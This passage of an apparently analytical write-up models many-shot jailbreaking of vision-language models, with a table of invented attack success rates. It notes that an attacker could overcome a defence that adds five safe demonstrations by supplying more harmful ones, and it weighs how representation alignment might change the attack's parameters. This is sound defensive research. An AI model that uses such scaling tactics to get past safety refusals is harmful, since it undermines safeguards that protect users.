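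The formula also suggests that an attacker could weaken the defence by adding more harmful demonstrations, because the gate always adds five safe ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the defence against eight harmful demonstrations. In one published example, it worked when the harmful demonstrations came from two categories of harm, but it and the other defences all failed when they came from four.

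### Which quantities representation alignment could change

Zhang and colleagues did not test representation alignment, so its likely effects can only be inferred from their formulas. The table starts with the invented values from the earlier example, changes one quantity at a time, and gives the attack success rate in each cell.

| Change | 0 demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 14.8% | 44.5% | 78.8% |
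| Starting probability $\lambda$ halved, to 0.01 | 5.8% | 10.2% | 31.7% | 77.6% |
| Evidence per demonstration $\alpha$ halved, to 0.25 | 6.5% | 8.9% | 14.8% | 44.5% |
| Harmful-mode rate $p_h$ halved, to 0.4 | 5.7% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |

Representation alignment seems most likely to lower the starting probability $\lambda$, or the safe-mode rate $p_s$, for requests whose harm is in a picture. With no attack, TGA made a model refuse harmful pictures more often, which fits either change. But halving $\lambda$ gives little protection, because an attacker could make up for it with one or two more demonstrations. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that instruction training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, but did not prevent many-shot jailbreaking.

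Lowering $\alpha$ would help more, but representation alignment could raise or lower it. A model that processes the pictures in harmful demonstrations more accurately may detect the danger and refuse, or it may follow the examples more readily. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) reports that models already turn text examples, picture examples and written instructions for the same task into similar internal vectors. Bringing picture representations closer to text could make that shared vector clearer, and the model would then follow picture demonstrations more reliably. It could also raise $\beta$, which would make safe demonstrations with pictures more effective.

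Nothing in the image pathway sets $p_h$, the chance of a harmful answer once the harmful mode is active. Lowering $p_h$ requires changing what the language model will write, as unlearning does.

Researchers could find out which of these quantities a method such as TGA changes by fitting the curve before and after applying it, using clean images and increasing numbers of demonstrations.
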